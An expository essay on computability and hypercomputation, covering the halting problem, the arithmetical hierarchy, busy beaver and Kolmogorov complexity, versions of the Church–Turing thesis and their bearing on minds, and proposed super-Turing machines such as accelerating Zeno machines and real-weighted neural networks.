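# Hypercomputation, intelligence and the limits of formal definitions of AI

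## Computable functions and the kinds of non-computability

Hypercomputation is any process that produces the values of a function no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite program and unlimited memory and time. Today's digital computers can compute only what a Turing machine can. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can solve certain precisely stated problems, and nobody has yet built a device that solves one of them.

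If being intelligent requires doing something no program can do, then no program could be fully intelligent, however large the computer. Some philosophers and physicists, most famously Roger Penrose, have argued that human mathematicians already do such a thing. Several leading definitions of an ideally intelligent machine also describe behaviour that no program can match exactly, which is odd for definitions of artificial intelligence. Both the argument and the definitions depend on what "no program can" means, and the phrase covers several quite different situations.

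### Turing machines

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite set, and it is always in one of finitely many internal states. At each step it scans one square. For every pair of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table specifies what, if anything, the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, leaving a blank square after each.

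A table of this kind is a finite piece of text, so Turing could code each machine as a single whole number (the number for his four-state example has more than forty digits). He then described a universal machine that, given the coded table of any machine on its tape, prints the same sequence as that machine. An ordinary computer runs software on the same principle.

A function is computable if some Turing machine, started with any input on its tape, stops with the function's value for that input written there. Addition is computable, and so is the function that gives 1 for prime numbers and 0 for the rest. The Church–Turing thesis holds that this definition covers every function an idealised human clerk could calculate by following rules.

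### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever on that input. Running the program does not solve the problem, because a program that has not stopped yet may still stop later.

If some program H solved the halting problem, a programmer could use it to write another program, q, which takes the text of a program p as input. q uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, q enters an endless loop, and if H outputs no, q stops. When q is run on its own text, it therefore stops if H outputs no and runs forever if H outputs yes. H is wrong about q in both cases, so no such program can exist.

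This is a diagonal argument. It uses a grid with a row for each program and a column for each program text used as input, in the same order. Each cell records whether the program stops or runs for ever on that input. The program q reverses each entry on the diagonal, so its row would have to differ from every row in the grid, including its own.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) shows that the usual textbook attribution of this result to Turing's 1936 paper needs qualifying. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. He proved that no machine can tell which machines go on printing digits forever. He called such machines "circle-free", and identifying them is a strictly harder problem than the halting problem. Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook has the argument about stopping, and Martin Davis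 introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

### Finite tables and uncountable functions

Any function with finitely many inputs is computable, because a program can store the value for each input in a table and look it up. This is true even of the question of which programs shorter than a million characters halt when run on a blank input. There are finitely many such programs, so some finite table lists the correct answer for each, and a program containing that table computes the function. Perhaps nobody knows how to fill in the table, but the definition of "computable" requires only that the program exist.

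Non-computability is therefore a property of infinite families of questions, not of single questions. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 744-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude. Within hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, other researchers had compiled the proof's code in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. A correct proof of the hypothesis shows that the 744-state machine never halts, but the general halting problem remains unsolvable.

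A person answers finitely many questions in a lifetime, and a finite table can reproduce any such set of answers. A list of intellectual achievements therefore cannot by itself prove that a non-computable process produced it. An argument that minds can do more than programs has to concern what a mind could do over an unlimited range of cases.

There are also far more functions than programs. Every program is a finite text, so one can list them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. A set that can be listed is called countable. The set of functions that assign 0 or 1 to each whole number is uncountable, because no list contains them all. Given a list f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, define g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n). The function g differs from f₀ at 0, from f₁ at 1, and from each fₙ at n, so it is not on the list. Since there are only countably many programs, only countably many of these functions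 have one.

Turing pointed out that no program can list all the computable sequences of 0s and 1s. If one could, applying the same construction to its list would give a computable sequence that is not on the list, a contradiction. To produce the list, a program would have to pick out the machines that print digits for ever, and this is how Turing arrived at his unsolvable problem. The counting argument is weaker evidence about minds than it looks, because most of the functions it supplies have no finite description in any language, so nobody could even state the problem of computing one of them.

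### Oracles and the arithmetical hierarchy

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked what would follow if a machine had help with problems it could not solve. He imagined "a kind of oracle" and declined to explain it, except to say that it could not be a machine. The rest of the device works from a table, like an ordinary Turing machine, but in one special state the oracle answers yes or no to a question written on the tape, and the answer determines the next state. A halting oracle answers questions about whether a given machine halts.

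Turing then applied his diagonal argument again, to machines with the oracle. An oracle extends the set of problems that machines can solve, but the argument shows that some problems always remain unsolvable. No machine with a given oracle can decide, for every machine with that same oracle, whether it prints digits without end. By an analogous argument, a machine with a halting oracle cannot solve the halting problem for machines with halting oracles.

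The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how far they are from being computable. A problem's rank is the number of alternating phrases "there is" and "for every" that must precede a test to state the problem, where the test is one that a program can always finish, such as "does program p stop on input x within t steps?".

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | there is a t such that … | p halts on input x |
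| Π₁ | for every t … | p never halts on input x |
| Σ₂ | there is an x such that for every t … | p runs for ever on some input |
| Π₂ | for every x there is a t such that … | p halts on every input |

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the general definition, in which a set is Σₙ if membership in it can be expressed as a computable test preceded by n alternating quantifiers, starting with "there is". A set is Πₙ if its complement is Σₙ, and Δₙ if it is both Σₙ and Πₙ. The Δ₁ sets are exactly the computable sets.

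Each level relates to the one below as halting relates to ordinary computation. For example, a computer with a halting oracle can look for an input on which a program p doesn't halt by checking each input in order with the oracle. If there is such an input, the search finds it, but if p halts on every input, the search never ends. Even with the oracle, the computer can't decide whether p halts on every input, just as an ordinary computer can't decide halting. Turing's circle-free problem is also at this higher level, because a machine is circle-free if for every n there is a time by which it has printed n digits.

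### Answers that converge without notice

An ordinary program can still give answers to the halting problem that are eventually correct. Given a program p, it prints "never halts" straight away, then runs p one step at a time and repeats its answer after each step. If p stops, the answer changes to "halts" and stays that way. For every p, the answer changes at most once and is correct from some point onwards. But while the answer is "never halts", the program gives no indication of whether it is final.

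Blanchard and colleagues analysed two small machines that show this in practice, each with five states. One halts after 47,176,870 steps, so the guessing program gives about 47 million wrong answers before it settles on the correct one. The other, called Skelet #1, never halts, so the program is correct from its first answer, but the machine enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Someone who saw only the first forty million answers for each machine would see "never halts" every time.

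Two papers from 1965 developed a theory of such procedures. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, counted a problem as solved in the limit if an algorithm produces an endless sequence of guesses that are all correct and the same after some finite point. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, let a decision procedure revise its answer any finite number of times, and did not require that one can tell when it has finished. He called such problems decidable by "empirical" means, in the sense that someone who always trusts the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes but is never sure of having made the last one.

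Putnam also showed that trial and error solves exactly the problems that are both Σ₂ and Π₂. These are the same problems that a program with a halting oracle solves outright. An ordinary computer can therefore eventually arrive at every answer that such a program would give, but the oracle makes it possible to know that the answer is final. Neither method can determine, for every program p, whether p halts on every input.

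The same distinctions apply to numerical quantities. Write 0 for "never halts" and 1 for "halts", and the guesses can rise but never fall. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the general definition: a function is lower semicomputable if a program produces approximations that never decrease and converge to the right value.<br>

A function is upper semicomputable if a program can approximate it from above, with values that never increase. "Semicomputable" on its own means approximable from below. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* states that a function with both properties is computable. To compute it, a program can run the two approximations side by side and stop when the gap between them is small enough.

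A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce approximations that converge to it, even if they move up and down along the way. One example is the function that is 1 if exactly one of two programs halts and 0 otherwise. The approximation starts at 0, changes to 1 when one program halts, and returns to 0 if the other halts too. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment for a preliminary answer. According to them, an ordinary Turing machine can approach limit computable quantities but nothing beyond them.

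The guess can take a very long time to settle, and no computable function bounds how long. If a program could compute, for each p, a number of steps after which the guess no longer changes, reading the guess after that many steps would solve the halting problem.

### The busy beaver function and Kolmogorov complexity

The busy beaver function S(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols makes before halting, when started on a blank tape. If such a machine is still running after S(n) steps, it will never halt. S(n) is a definite number because there are only finitely many n-state machines. Tibor Radó introduced the function in 1962 because he wanted a simple example of a non-computable function. *The Busy Beaver Competition*, a 2009 survey, points out that a function built by the diagonal argument depends on an arbitrary choice of list, whereas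 Radó's definition is natural and unambiguous.

A program that computed S could solve the halting problem for blank tapes, because an n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt. A computable upper bound on S would work equally well. No program can solve this problem, so neither S nor any upper bound on it is computable. *Generating Candidate Busy Beaver Machines (Or How to Build the Zany Zoo)* (2016) recounts Radó's own proof, which showed that the busy beaver function grows faster than every computable function. The function is nevertheless semicomputable, because if all the n-state machines are run in parallel, the length of the longest run completed so far approaches S(n) from below.

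Kolmogorov complexity is approached from the opposite direction. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal machine. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes it as the length of the ultimately compressed version of a file. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Switching to another suitable universal machine changes the values by at most a fixed number of bits.

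The proof that no program computes this quantity resembles Berry's paradox, in which the nine-word phrase "the smallest number not definable in under twelve words" seems to define that number. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a program could compute complexity. Then another program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least a billion bits. This second program would contain the complexity calculator, a few more instructions and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write. If the required complexity is large enough, the program's length is far below it, yet the program prints a string that no program so short can print.

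Upper estimates of the length of the shortest program that prints a string are easy to compute. One can run every program up to roughly the length of the string for t steps and take the length of the shortest that has printed it. As t grows, the estimate falls to the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has done so. Vitányi shows that for every t the estimate is still too high for infinitely many strings. It may be possible to find individual values, but no program can give the correct value for infinitely many strings and no value for the rest. With a halting oracle, one could find the exact value by leaving out the programs that never stop, running the others to the end and picking the shortest that prints the string.

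### Random, chaotic, intractable, unprovable

People often use "non-computable" loosely for anything that is hard to predict or prove. Randomness is the concept closest to non-computability, but a random string can be computable. Most strings are random in the sense that they have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. By the counting argument in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), at least 1,023 out of every 1,024 strings of a given length have a complexity no more than ten bits below that length. A record of a thousand coin tosses is therefore almost certainly random in this sense, but it is still computable because a program can contain the whole record and print it.

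The infinite sequence recording whether each program halts is non-computable but far from random. Knowing how many of the first million programs halt, a number of about 20 bits, is enough to reproduce the answers for all of them. One can run the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. An infinite sequence of coin tosses is, with probability one, both non-computable and no help in solving the halting problem.

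Chaotic systems are sensitive to their starting point. For example, suppose a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced by 4x(1 − x). A small error roughly doubles at each step on average, so a starting value measured to ten decimal places is almost useless for predicting the fortieth term. The prediction fails because the measurement is inexact. If the starting value is exactly 0.3, a program using exact fractions can compute every later term.

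An intractable problem is computable, but solving it takes too much time or memory. A problem is tractable if the time and memory needed to solve it grow moderately with its size, usually as a polynomial. Leike and Hutter give chess as an example of a game that exhaustive search would solve, given unlimited computing power. Ordinary chess is finite, so a lookup table for perfect play exists. Chess on an n by n board is also computable, but the time any program needs to solve it grows exponentially with n.

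Unprovability is relative to a system of axioms. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts only if it finds one. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot prove the value of S(748) either. But S(748) is a single whole number, so some program prints it, and a stronger set of axioms might settle what it is. The halting problem is non-computable whichever axioms one adopts. Its non-computability does imply some unprovability, because no system of axioms with mechanically checkable proofs can prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts" without also proving some falsehoods. If a system could, one could run any program while searching for a proof that it never halts. Either the program would halt or the search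 would find a proof, which would solve the halting problem.

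## What the Church–Turing thesis says about minds

The Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936, is about calculation by a person who follows written rules. Philosophers and scientists often cite it as a reason to believe that a computer could do whatever a brain does, which is a much broader claim. Several stronger claims are now also called the Church–Turing thesis. Some of them would settle many questions about minds if they were true, but the evidence for the original thesis does not support them.

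### The clerk

When Turing wrote his paper, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) formulate the original thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that an idealised human computer can. The idealised clerk never gets bored, dies or runs out of paper, but has no special talents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the clerk's method must consist of finitely many exact instructions, reach its result in finitely many steps, need no equipment except pencil and paper, and demand "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity".

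So the thesis describes what people can do when they are not using the abilities that usually count as intelligence. Turing distinguished rule-following from intelligence. In a 1948 passage quoted in Piccinini's *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007), he wrote that an infant's mind needs both "discipline" and "initiative" to become intelligent, and that his discussion of rule-following had covered only discipline.

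Turing's main argument for the thesis starts from the clerk's limitations. Copeland and Shagrir list five constraints:

1. The symbols in view and the clerk's "state of mind" together determine what the clerk does next.
2. The clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols or squares at once.
3. When the clerk looks at new squares, each lies within a fixed distance of one just observed.
4. A simple operation changes at most one symbol.
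5. Only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation.

A clerk who satisfies these constraints faces finitely many combinations of state and visible symbols, so a finite table can list the response to each. A Turing machine can follow that table, taking one or more steps for each of the clerk's. This holds however rich the states of mind are, as long as there are finitely many. Turing also showed that the clerk could do without states of mind by writing a note after each step, with instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note.

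Kurt Gödel, who otherwise admired this analysis, objected to the fifth constraint. He wrote that a mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might grow towards infinity. The objection has little force when applied to a clerk with a fixed set of instructions, because, as Piccinini points out, instructions of finite length can distinguish only finitely many states, but it is more serious for thinking in general.

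Other evidence also supports the thesis. Nobody has found a counterexample, and four definitions of computability that appeared independently in 1936 cover exactly the same functions. The definitions could still share a mistake. In the 1920s a smaller class, the primitive recursive functions, looked like a candidate for everything calculable, until Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside it in 1928. Turing's constraints are better evidence because they explain why a clerk could not do more. The thesis follows from them as a theorem, but whether they capture everything a clerk might do is a matter of judgement. Turing thought the status of such a thesis was "something between a theorem and a definition". Almost all logicians accept the thesis.

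### Stronger theses under the same name

Many textbooks state the thesis in terms of algorithms instead of a clerk. Modern computer science includes algorithms that no clerk could carry out as written. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, every cell of an unlimited grid changes at the same moment, whereas Turing's clerk changes one symbol at a time. A Turing machine can still work out the result, and the algorithmic thesis holds that this is true of every algorithm. Turing's constraints on the clerk cannot establish this thesis, because some of them are limits on human beings. The computer scientist Jon Doyle has suggested that letting a molecule settle into equilibrium might count as a basic step of a procedure. If such steps produced a non-computable function and computer scientists accepted the procedure as an algorithm, the algorithmic thesis would be false.

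Another version, the extended thesis, claims that an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers can simulate any reasonable computing device without taking enormously longer. Quantum computers are the likely exception, because a quantum algorithm can factorise large numbers far faster than any known conventional method. They would still compute only Turing-computable functions, so this exception does not bear on whether minds are computable.

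The physical Church–Turing thesis comes in three strengths, which Copeland and Shagrir call modest, bold and super-bold.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A Turing machine can compute whatever an idealised clerk can | A pencil-and-paper method for a non-computable function | Almost universally accepted |
| Algorithmic | Some program in a Turing-equivalent language expresses every algorithm | An accepted algorithm for a non-computable function | Widely assumed, less secure than the original |
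| Extended | An ordinary computer with random numbers can efficiently simulate any reasonable computing device | A realistic device with an insurmountable advantage in speed | Disputed because of quantum computers |
| Modest physical | Every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing-computable | A working hypercomputer | Open |
| Bold physical | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy | A physical process of any kind that no program can simulate in this way | Open |
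| Super-bold physical | A Turing machine can calculate every aspect of every physical system's behaviour to any chosen accuracy | A physical question whose answers no program can calculate | Open for realistic systems |

The super-bold thesis implies the bold one, which implies the modest one. A universal Turing machine shows the difference between the bold and super-bold theses. A program can reproduce each of the machine's movements, so the machine is consistent with the bold thesis. But no program can determine, for every input, whether the machine will ever halt, which is a question about its behaviour. So if an idealised machine with an endless tape counts as a physical system, the super-bold thesis is false.

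Copeland and Shagrir found "not a shred of evidence" that the super-bold thesis fails in the actual universe, but thought it premature to call the thesis true. Theorists have described hypothetical machines that would violate even the modest thesis, though nobody has shown that one could exist. Randomness is a more immediate difficulty, because an endless sequence of truly random digits is almost certainly non-computable. A system that could produce one would refute the super-bold thesis and, on Piccinini's reading, the bold one too. Defenders can still make the weaker claim that a program with a source of random numbers can reproduce the probabilities.

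### From physics to thought

The usual argument that minds are computable is that thought is a physical process and all physical processes are computable. Roger Penrose accepts that thought is physical but denies that all physical processes are computable.

The argument needs the bold thesis as its claim about physical processes. The original thesis is too weak because it covers only the calculations of clerks. The modest thesis is also too weak because it covers only systems that compute, and whether the brain computes is part of the dispute. The super-bold thesis is stronger than necessary, since a program might simulate a brain moment by moment even if no program could answer every question about what that brain would eventually do.

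Copeland uses the term "Church–Turing fallacy" for attempts to derive the conclusion from the original thesis or from Church's and Turing's theorems. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry collects examples. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that, by Turing's results, a standard digital computer with enough memory and time "can compute any rule-governed input-output function". Turing's results imply the opposite, because the answers to the halting problem follow a definite rule but no digital computer can produce them all. Even John Searle, best known for arguing that running a program is not enough to have a mind, thought it followed trivially from "Church's thesis" that a digital computer could simulate the brain.

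One could repair the argument by adding the premise that all thinking follows an effective procedure, a method a clerk could use. The original thesis would then apply. In 1978, Daniel Dennett offered a reason to accept something like this premise. A theory that explains intelligence must not rely on parts that are themselves intelligent, so its most basic operations must be ones that "any fool can do", and the thesis covers those operations. Piccinini agrees that the basic parts must be unintelligent, but replies that they need not be steps in a procedure. A stomach has unintelligent parts, and nobody explains digestion as the execution of instructions. In his view, whether the brain follows procedures is a question for neuroscience.

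Piccinini also thinks the bold thesis would give believers in a computational mind only a "Pyrrhic victory". It would apply to every physical system, not just brains, so it could not explain what is special about thinking. This is a fair objection to using the thesis to support a theory of how the mind works. It matters less for whether a program could do what a mind does, because if the bold thesis were true, some program could simulate a brain to any chosen accuracy, even if the brain itself computes nothing.

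### Does the original thesis cover machines?

Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, argues that Copeland's reading, on which Church and Turing were concerned only with human calculation, is too narrow. In his 1936 paper, Turing called a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal. In a 1947 lecture, he said that he had found "rule of thumb" processes and "machine processes" to be synonymous. Calculating machines had existed for centuries, and Müller finds it odd to suppose that Turing's unsolvable problem was unsolvable for people but perhaps not for machines. On his reading, the thesis covers every step-by-step procedure, whoever or whatever carries it out.

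Copeland distinguishes the original thesis from what he calls the maximality thesis, that Turing machines can compute every function any machine can generate. Müller calls the maximality thesis a straw man because it omits the requirement that the machine follow an algorithm, which makes it easy to attack with devices that work on continuous quantities.

The evidence from Turing's words is less clear than Müller suggests. In the same 1947 lecture, Turing explained that by a "machine process" he meant one that the type of machine in his 1936 paper could carry out, so the remark about synonyms may just restate the original thesis. But the argument about minds does not depend on who is right, because Müller's broader thesis still applies only to step-by-step procedures. He thinks there is good reason to believe that continuous mechanisms could compute more than a Turing machine. Applying his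 version to the brain would still require showing that the brain follows an algorithm.

Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, tried to extend the analysis to machines. In 1980 he replaced the clerk's limitations with physical ones, such as a minimum size for a machine's parts and a maximum speed for its signals. He proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any device that satisfies four principles of this kind, even if the device has many parts working at once. He intended the principles to cover all discrete, deterministic machines, but critics have described hypothetical exceptions. Gandy excluded continuous systems, and standard models in neuroscience describe the brain as continuous.

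### When a physical process counts as computing

Dresner (2008) accepts that the original thesis is about people and asks why, then, its physical counterpart should be so hard to refute. Piccinini's account of computation suggests one possible answer. *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini 2011) defends the modest thesis by restricting what counts as a computation. Under its usability constraint, a physical process is a computation only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the desired values of a function.

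Schmitz's *On Epistemically Useful Physical Computation* lists the four parts of this constraint. An observer must be able to start the process and read its result. The process must run without intuition or guesswork. It must handle different inputs without a redesign, and any result it gives must be correct. These conditions resemble those on the clerk's method, so it is less surprising that the same limit seems to apply.

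If the clicks from a lump of radioactive material formed a random, non-computable sequence, the sequence would still not answer any question that someone had asked beforehand. Similarly, if someone threw a ball a non-computable number of metres, they could not read that number off, as Schmitz remarks. Piccinini argues that nobody has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be usable in the required sense, and that the proposals are therefore far from refuting the modest thesis.

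Schmitz argues that this reasoning is circular. To know which computers finite observers could build, we must know which physical operations they can perform reliably. But those operations could also serve as steps in a computation, so they are the ones we were trying to identify. According to Schmitz, Piccinini avoids the circularity by tacitly assuming that builders use only Turing-computable operations. Schmitz considers this a good default but warns that it may make the modest thesis look more probable than it is.

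The constraint is useful for thinking about brains even if one rejects it as a definition of computing. A non-computable process in the brain would make a person more intelligent only if it dependably helped them answer questions or choose actions. Random noise in neurons might violate the bold thesis without helping with either.

### Finite brains

Another argument for computable minds does not rely on the bold thesis. If a brain can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, a finite table can describe what it does in each of them, and every finite table is computable. Judson Webb argued along these lines in 1980. Piccinini replied that Turing's reason for limiting the number of states of mind applied only to calculation, and that physics normally describes a system as having a continuum of states. Webb had mentioned that a physical limit on the number of states would support his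 case, but gave no reason to believe there is one.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed such a limit a year later. Using arguments about black holes and thermodynamics, he concluded that a sphere of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits of information, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For a brain of 1.5 kilograms in a sphere of radius 7 centimetres, with the energy of its mass included, the limit is about 2.7 × 10⁴² bits. The number of distinguishable states is at most 2 raised to that power, which is immense but finite.

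If the states and possible inputs are finite and each combination has a fixed outcome, the argument is hard to reject. It holds whatever physics produces each outcome, even if that physics is non-computable. The conclusion also holds for a person with unlimited paper, because a finite table and unlimited paper are enough to make a Turing machine. The Bekenstein bound would limit all thinking to a finite number of states, as Turing's fifth constraint does for calculation. It would also answer Gödel's objection, except for a mind whose brain could grow without limit.

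The assumption that outcomes are fixed is questionable, though. The laws governing the brain might change over time in a non-computable way. Outcomes might depend on chance, and a program could then at best match the probabilities. The brain might also receive non-computable information from its surroundings, which the bound does not restrict. And the table describes one step at a time, so it works only if the brain does not pass through infinitely many steps in a finite time.

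In quantum mechanics, the bound counts only the states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. A single quantum bit has two such states but a continuum of possible ones, so a table of distinguishable states leaves out part of what determines the system's future. A program can still follow the system approximately by rounding, and over any fixed period it can keep the error as small as required by carrying enough digits.

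Even without these complications, the finite-information argument cannot show that the brain contains no non-computable process. Suppose a box the size of a brain contained a halting oracle that worked for every question short enough to fit inside. The box would also have finitely many states, so some program would match all its answers. The argument shows only that a program with the same behaviour exists. A lookup table for a brain at the Bekenstein limit would have vastly more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). A far shorter program may exist, but the bound gives no reason to expect one and no help in finding it.

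### How close a simulation has to be

The bold thesis and the rounding argument both imply that computers can simulate a brain approximately, so it matters whether an approximate simulation would be intelligent. Piccinini warns that if any degree of error is acceptable, it is trivially true that computers can approximate every physical system. Under a stricter standard, chaotic systems are a problem because a simulation soon diverges from the real system, and the brain may well be chaotic.

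A simulation can, however, be intelligent without predicting what a particular brain will do next. A weather model that is wrong about the rain on a given day three weeks ahead can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, a simulated mathematician might try different ideas in a different order from the original and be just as good at mathematics. Brains work despite constant small disturbances from heat and chemical noise, and an ability that depended on the exact value of some quantity, to infinitely many decimal places, would not survive them. A simulation whose errors resemble ordinary noise should therefore preserve any ability that the brain has reliably. People who agree about the simulation's behaviour can still disagree about whether it would be conscious.

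No such simulation could preserve an ability to answer every halting question, however long the program, with at least a 90 per cent chance of being right on each one. If a program could calculate the probability that a mind with this ability would give each answer, to within 10 percentage points, it could report the likelier answer and always be right. It would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So if human beings had an ability like this, no program could simulate them even approximately.

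## Machines that would exceed a Turing machine, and whether physics allows them

If a person or a machine could answer every halting question, some physical process would have to make that possible. Logicians and physicists have designed theoretical devices that would do it. Nearly all of them rely on something infinite, such as infinitely many steps completed in one second or a quantity with infinitely many exact digits, so the main question about each is whether that is physically possible.

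### Infinitely many steps in one second

In 1927, nine years before Turing's paper, the mathematician Hermann Weyl raised the possibility of a machine that works faster and faster. It takes half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over the next, then an eighth, and so on. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, it gets through infinitely many steps in one second. In every other respect it is an ordinary Turing machine. Potgieter (2011), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, gives a program with which it would solve the halting problem for any machine m and input n:

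1. Write 0 in the first square of the output tape.
2. Run m on n for one step, then again from the start for two steps, then for three, and so on without end.
3. If m halts during any of these runs, write 1 in the first square.

After one second the square contains 1 if m halts on n and 0 if it doesn't. This is the guessing program for the halting problem, run on a machine that completes all its steps within one second. On an ordinary computer a 0 might still change later, but on the accelerating machine it is final after one second. For example, the accelerating machine needs more than 10¹⁵ steps to determine that the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps halts, but it still writes the 1 in time, with less than 2 to the power −10¹⁵ of a second left.

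The machine has no last step, so it is hard to say what state it is in at one second. In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times at this accelerating pace, and argued that afterwards it could be neither on nor off. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the instructions fix the lamp's state at every moment before the end but not at the end, when it could be either on or off without contradiction. Müller calls this the "Benacerraf gap" and argues that it affects the halting program too, because the instructions determine what is in the output square at every moment before one second but not at one second.

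The gap for that square closes if we assume, as in ordinary physics, that a mark stays as it is unless something changes it. Müller objects that a machine with a principle of this kind could also compute impossible things, such as the highest natural number. He considers special rules for problems like halting and finds none that works. But it is hard to see what is wrong with the narrower principle that a square keeps its symbol once it has stopped changing. This applies to the output square of the halting program, which changes at most once, from 0 to 1, but not to a display that counts upwards, which never stops changing.

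If m never halts, the accelerating machine may have moved along its tape without limit, so its head has no definite position after one second. Some programs also leave no readable output. Potgieter describes one that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart, in blocks of a hundred numbers. It writes 0 in the output square before searching each block and changes it to 1 if the block contains a pair. The square ends up at 0 if there are only finitely many twin primes, but if there are infinitely many, it keeps changing and has no final value.

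Potgieter therefore counts a result only if the output square settles. Under this rule accelerating machines solve the ordinary halting problem, but none can determine, for every accelerating machine, whether its output square settles. Suppose an accelerating machine Y could. Then one could build a machine X that runs Y on a given machine's text. X flips its own output square at every step while Y's output is "settles", and leaves the square unchanged while Y's output is "does not settle". When X runs on its own text, its square settles exactly if Y's final output is "does not settle". So Y's output for X is wrong, by the same diagonal argument as for ordinary machines.

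Joel David Hamkins introduced infinite-time Turing machines, which give such runs a rigorous theory by adding a rule for what happens after infinitely many steps. A square that has settled keeps its symbol, and a square that has switched between 0 and 1 forever shows 1, so Thomson's lamp would be on. The head returns to the start of the tape, and the machine enters a special state, from which it can continue for infinitely many more steps. To find out whether a program p halts on every input, a machine can run p on each input in turn, switching a chosen square to 1 and back to 0 each time p halts. After infinitely many steps, that square shows 1 exactly if p halts on every input. An ordinary computer cannot decide this question even with a halting oracle. Longer runs solve every problem in the arithmetical hierarchy and some beyond it.

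The theory is consistent, but its rule for infinite runs is a definition, not a law of nature. Potgieter points out that nobody has suggested how to build such devices and calls them "machines" in name only.

The simpler accelerating machine also faces physical obstacles. Its hundredth step lasts less than 10⁻³⁰ seconds, in which light travels less than a millionth of the width of a proton. Its 144th step is shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, a scale at which physicists expect their present theories to fail. The machine's parts would have to shrink without limit, which is impossible with real matter because it consists of atoms. A Newtonian universe with infinitely divisible matter might allow it, and Müller mentions a design for a machine in such a universe.

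### Networks with infinitely exact weights

In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied neural networks that run at ordinary speed but store exact real numbers. Each network has a fixed number of units, and each unit has an activity between 0 and 1. At every tick, each unit takes a weighted sum of the activities of the units that feed into it, using fixed weights, and adds a constant. It then applies a function σ that replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

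What such a network can compute depends on its weights. If they are all rational numbers (fractions), these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. A program can simulate the network using exact fractions, and a network can simulate a Turing machine by storing the tape's contents in the digits of a unit's activity. If the weights can be any real numbers, then for every yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, computable or not, some network answers correctly for every string.

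The extra power comes from storing the answers in a weight. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let r be the number between 0 and 1 whose kth digit in base 4 is 3 if program k halts and 1 if it doesn't. A network can read the first digit by computing σ(4r − 2), which is 0 if the digit is 1, because r is then at most 1/2, and 1 if the digit is 3, because r is then at least 3/4. Subtracting the digit from 4r moves every remaining digit one place forward, so the network can repeat the procedure and get the answer for program k after k rounds.

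The logician Martin Davis, known for his work on Hilbert's tenth problem (De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues, *Martin Davis*, 2025), objected that the network produces a non-computable answer only because someone has already built that answer into the weights. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because if a program could compute the weight r, it could also compute everything the network does with r. The network is in effect one of Turing's oracle machines, with the weight as the oracle.

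Nature might supply the non-computable weight. If physical quantities are real numbers, almost all of their possible values are non-computable, since there are only countably many programs. But the weight also has to be the right one for answering halting questions, and a weight that arose by chance would, with probability one, be useless for that. Setting the weight deliberately would require knowing the answers first. Training the network would not help either, because a training program that starts from computable data and weights can only produce computable weights.

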